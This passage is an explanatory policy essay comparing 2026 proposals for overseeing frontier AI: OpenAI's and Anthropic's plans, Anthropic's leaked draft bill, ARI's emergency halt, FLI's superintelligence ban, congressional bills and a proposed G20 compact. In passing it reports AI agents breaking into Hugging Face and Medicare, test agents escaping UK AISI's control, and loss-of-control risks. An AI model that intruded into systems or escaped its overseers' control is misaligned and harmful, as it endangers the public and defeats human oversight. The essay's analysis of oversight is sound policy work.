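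OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, Khan (2026) warned that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them might take years. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, also suggested that legislators consider letting the government run the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are running.

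### Testing with a power to block

Eight days after OpenAI called for public oversight, Anthropic called for more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground. He wants outside experts to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

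Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply the duties to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. Anthropic offered several options for the power to block and suggested that a government might start with a lighter version.

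In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company told reporters that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two documents differ a good deal.

| Question | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
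| Who can be an evaluator? | Evaluators who meet government standards, possibly with a licence | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department and certifies themselves |
| What justifies blocking a model? | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
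| Who decides? | The agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | A federal court |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft also requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the company, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. The department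 could never set standards for evaluators, and Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's account is partly fair, because going to court was already an option in June. But it dropped the provision that would have let officials stop a company simply for failing to get a proper evaluation, which is far easier to prove than imminent disaster. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want a judge involved, since if this bill had been law in June, officials would probably have needed a court order to make the company switch off Fable 5. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic now worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

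Hashim did praise the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would give officials more power. Under its August plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and government examiners would check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could later help check whether companies follow their frameworks, but could never decide whether the frameworks are good enough. In an emergency, a senior official could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model would stay available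 until the government won its case.

ARI's plan also covers the stage that governments see least. Companies would report quarterly on how far AI has automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. States could still pass stricter laws, and the plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### A halt until superintelligence is safe

The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by MIT professor Max Tegmark, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

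Ball objected in their debate that no law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. He added that researchers would have to build at least parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe. A ban might therefore leave the work to a single government-approved group, which he thought could also be dangerous.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system's benefits outweighed its harms, as drug companies do. He used thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as his example, but wrongly said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. The FDA had refused to approve the drug, and most of the victims were born in other countries, which supports his argument better than the version he told.

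Tegmark also compared AI to nuclear reactors, whose builders have to calculate that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators likewise approve an aircraft largely by checking its parts, but nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. Testing the whole model is a poor substitute, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs that resemble real use, all without a failure. A strict standard of proof might therefore amount to a ban for years. Tegmark would accept that, since he thinks the burden of proof should be on the companies.

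### How soon severe harm could come

Amodei believes that biological risks may soon follow the hacking risks of 2026, and that serious risks from AI acting by itself may come soon after. Hashim reported that Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Ball considered the gravest dangers possible but less likely. In late 2025 he expected an AI system to have largely solved mathematics by about 2030 without threatening humanity.

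In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal, which supports the view that AI hacking would cause trouble early. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic also supports this view. But neither break-in killed anyone, and warnings about biological weapons or loss of human control still rest mainly on tests and forecasts. This evidence is enough to justify compulsory testing and incident reports. Whether it justifies a halt depends on how much weight one gives to a disaster that would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

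### Whether companies can police themselves

Ball said in the debate that he did not think OpenAI would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government, and he thought the same of the other leading developers. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer Mythos Preview only to selected partners supports his view.

The Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins both came mainly from internal models, so a company that releases models carefully can still be careless about using them in-house. OpenAI was also slow to report the Medicare breach. Self-policing has therefore failed most clearly in internal use and reporting. OpenAI's proposed pre-release test would do little by itself to fix these problems, but its plan also includes regular outside assessments of internal use, which would help more.

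### Whether governments are competent

Public oversight also has a mixed record. CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week, but CAISI's leadership kept changing, the order against Fable 5 came without details, and UK AISI lost control of its own test agents.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, describing the June decisions as "almost vibes-based". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and therefore hired no experts. If he is right, the government was incompetent partly because it started late, and keeping oversight small would make the next emergency worse.

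All of this supports Winter and Bullock's advice to hire experts first, and OpenAI's to add duties only as CAISI grows. But that sequence has limits, because the White House used blunt powers in June without waiting for a competent agency. Opposing a new law therefore doesn't guarantee restraint. A statute with narrow grounds for action and quick appeals might have restricted officials more than having no statute did.

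### What delay costs against China

Koonin argues that rules that slow American and allied developers, but not their rivals, amount to "strategic abdication". The competitive harm depends on what the rule delays. UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are four to seven months behind at hacking. If so, a 30-day test before release is equivalent to between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

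Even that overstates the loss, because the developer can usually keep using the model and training its successor during the test. The developer loses sales and its customers lose a month of use, but the country's most advanced model is no worse. A rule that stopped internal use during testing, as the White House framework reportedly would in part, would shrink the U.S. lead more, and a halt to development would shrink it the most. If only the United States stopped, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the lead could be gone in four to seven months. Tegmark's proposal therefore needs Chinese cooperation far more than Anthropic's does.

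### Whether mistakes can be undone

If Anthropic's account is right, officials switched off a harmless model in June, and the public had it back in 19 days. Customers lost work and the company lost money, but both could recover, whereas deaths from an attack can't be reversed. This favours a short emergency halt such as ARI's over requiring officials to win in court before they can act.

But laws are harder to reverse than orders. Anthropic's October draft would override state rules and bar the Commerce Department from ever setting its own, so only Congress could fix a mistake. ARI would let the regulator revise the standards, but never in a way that lowered the margin of safety. Companies might have to follow a pointless standard for years.

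### Who has changed position

Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because, Amodei wrote, nobody then knew exactly what form the risks would take. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview, which he says proved that AI models now have strategic consequences for whole countries. The October draft was a partial retreat, and Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

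The Trump administration changed its position more abruptly. Ball recalled that a draft order leaked in late 2025 had called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion". Seven months later, officials were restricting releases. The new models were the main cause, though President Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

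Parts of the industry then began to want the rules they had opposed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Companies that once had no rules now faced unpredictable ones, which made a clear law more appealing.

Commercial interest may explain some of the company proposals too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its own dominance. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small companies, but Khan pointed out that tests and audits like those in OpenAI's similar plan add costs for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. The accusation is plausible, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong, and ARI's plan, which no developer wrote, is stricter than both Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

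### Harms that are already here

OpenAI's plan covers catastrophic risks but, as Khan noted, leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, which prompt most AI regulation today. She considered this focus defensible but convenient for developers, because it shifts much of the work to government and avoids the harms that make ordinary products expensive to run. Anthropic's list of four dangers omits them too, although Amodei separately proposes wage insurance and better statistics on lost jobs.

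One answer is to divide the work of oversight. Koonin thinks rules on how employers, lenders and hospitals use AI are feasible and already coming, and that developing frontier models is a separate regulatory problem. The October draft leaves state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. But money and attention are limited, and an agency that spends its whole budget on hacking tests will learn little about everyday harms.

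Preventing disasters and protecting people from present harms compete less as aims after a model is released. Usage figures and incident reports can reveal both an attack on a power grid and a biased hiring tool, if the law doesn't limit reports to disasters. A legislature that wanted to address present harms could broaden the reporting rules to cover them without expanding the power to block models.

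### Rules between countries

A national regulator can't stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

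The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to seek international agreement. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Waiting for those principles could delay the legal access to models that British MPs want, and the compact does not seem to require Britain to wait. Britain might also persuade other countries to accept independent checks more easily if it had already made them compulsory at home.

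Koonin expects broad treaties to fail because countries keep their promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. He would seek narrow bans on uses with few benefits, such as AI-designed biological weapons or attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Niall Ferguson, a historian and colleague at Hoover, instead wants a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control.

OpenAI suggests the smaller step of having national testing institutes agree on how to measure AI's ability to speed up its own development. This would require little trust between governments, since each could run the same test. But even the US and British governments quarrelled in September over who should test first, so the compact should probably begin with incident warnings, because countries give up less by sharing them.

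### What the public wants

Surveys show strong support for oversight, but the results depend on the wording. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Given two options, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The question gave no details of the rules or of how much they would slow development.

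Tegmark said in the debate that 95% of Americans in a new poll didn't want a race to superintelligence. He didn't give the sample or wording, but he was probably referring to his institute's survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, in which about 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Only 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That is still a large majority, but the institute is a campaigning group, and few respondents can have thought much about how anyone would prove such AI safe and controllable.

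Both surveys predate Mythos Preview and the agent break-ins of 2026, so public opinion may have changed since then. They show that most Americans already wanted safety rules. Neither survey included a question about whether people would prefer OpenAI's tests to Anthropic's power to block.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of these plans. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

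The main safety bill is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for evaluators.

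It grew out of the two sponsors' Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed it.

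| Proposal | Main purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Broad federal AI law and a three-year limit on state rules | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, safety frameworks and incident reports | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |
| Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Still under negotiation | Talks had stalled by 29 September 2026 |
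| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation and a narrow power to block | Not introduced when it leaked in October 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protection for employees and contractors | Introduced May 2025 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary reporting of AI use at work | Introduced April 2026 |

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by 17 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Senate negotiators would even introduce a bill before the November election.

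State laws are the hardest part of any deal. Developers want a single national rule, while safety groups don't want to give up California's and New York's laws for something weaker. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) of the think tank TechFreedom expects that overriding state laws will require votes from both parties. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse.
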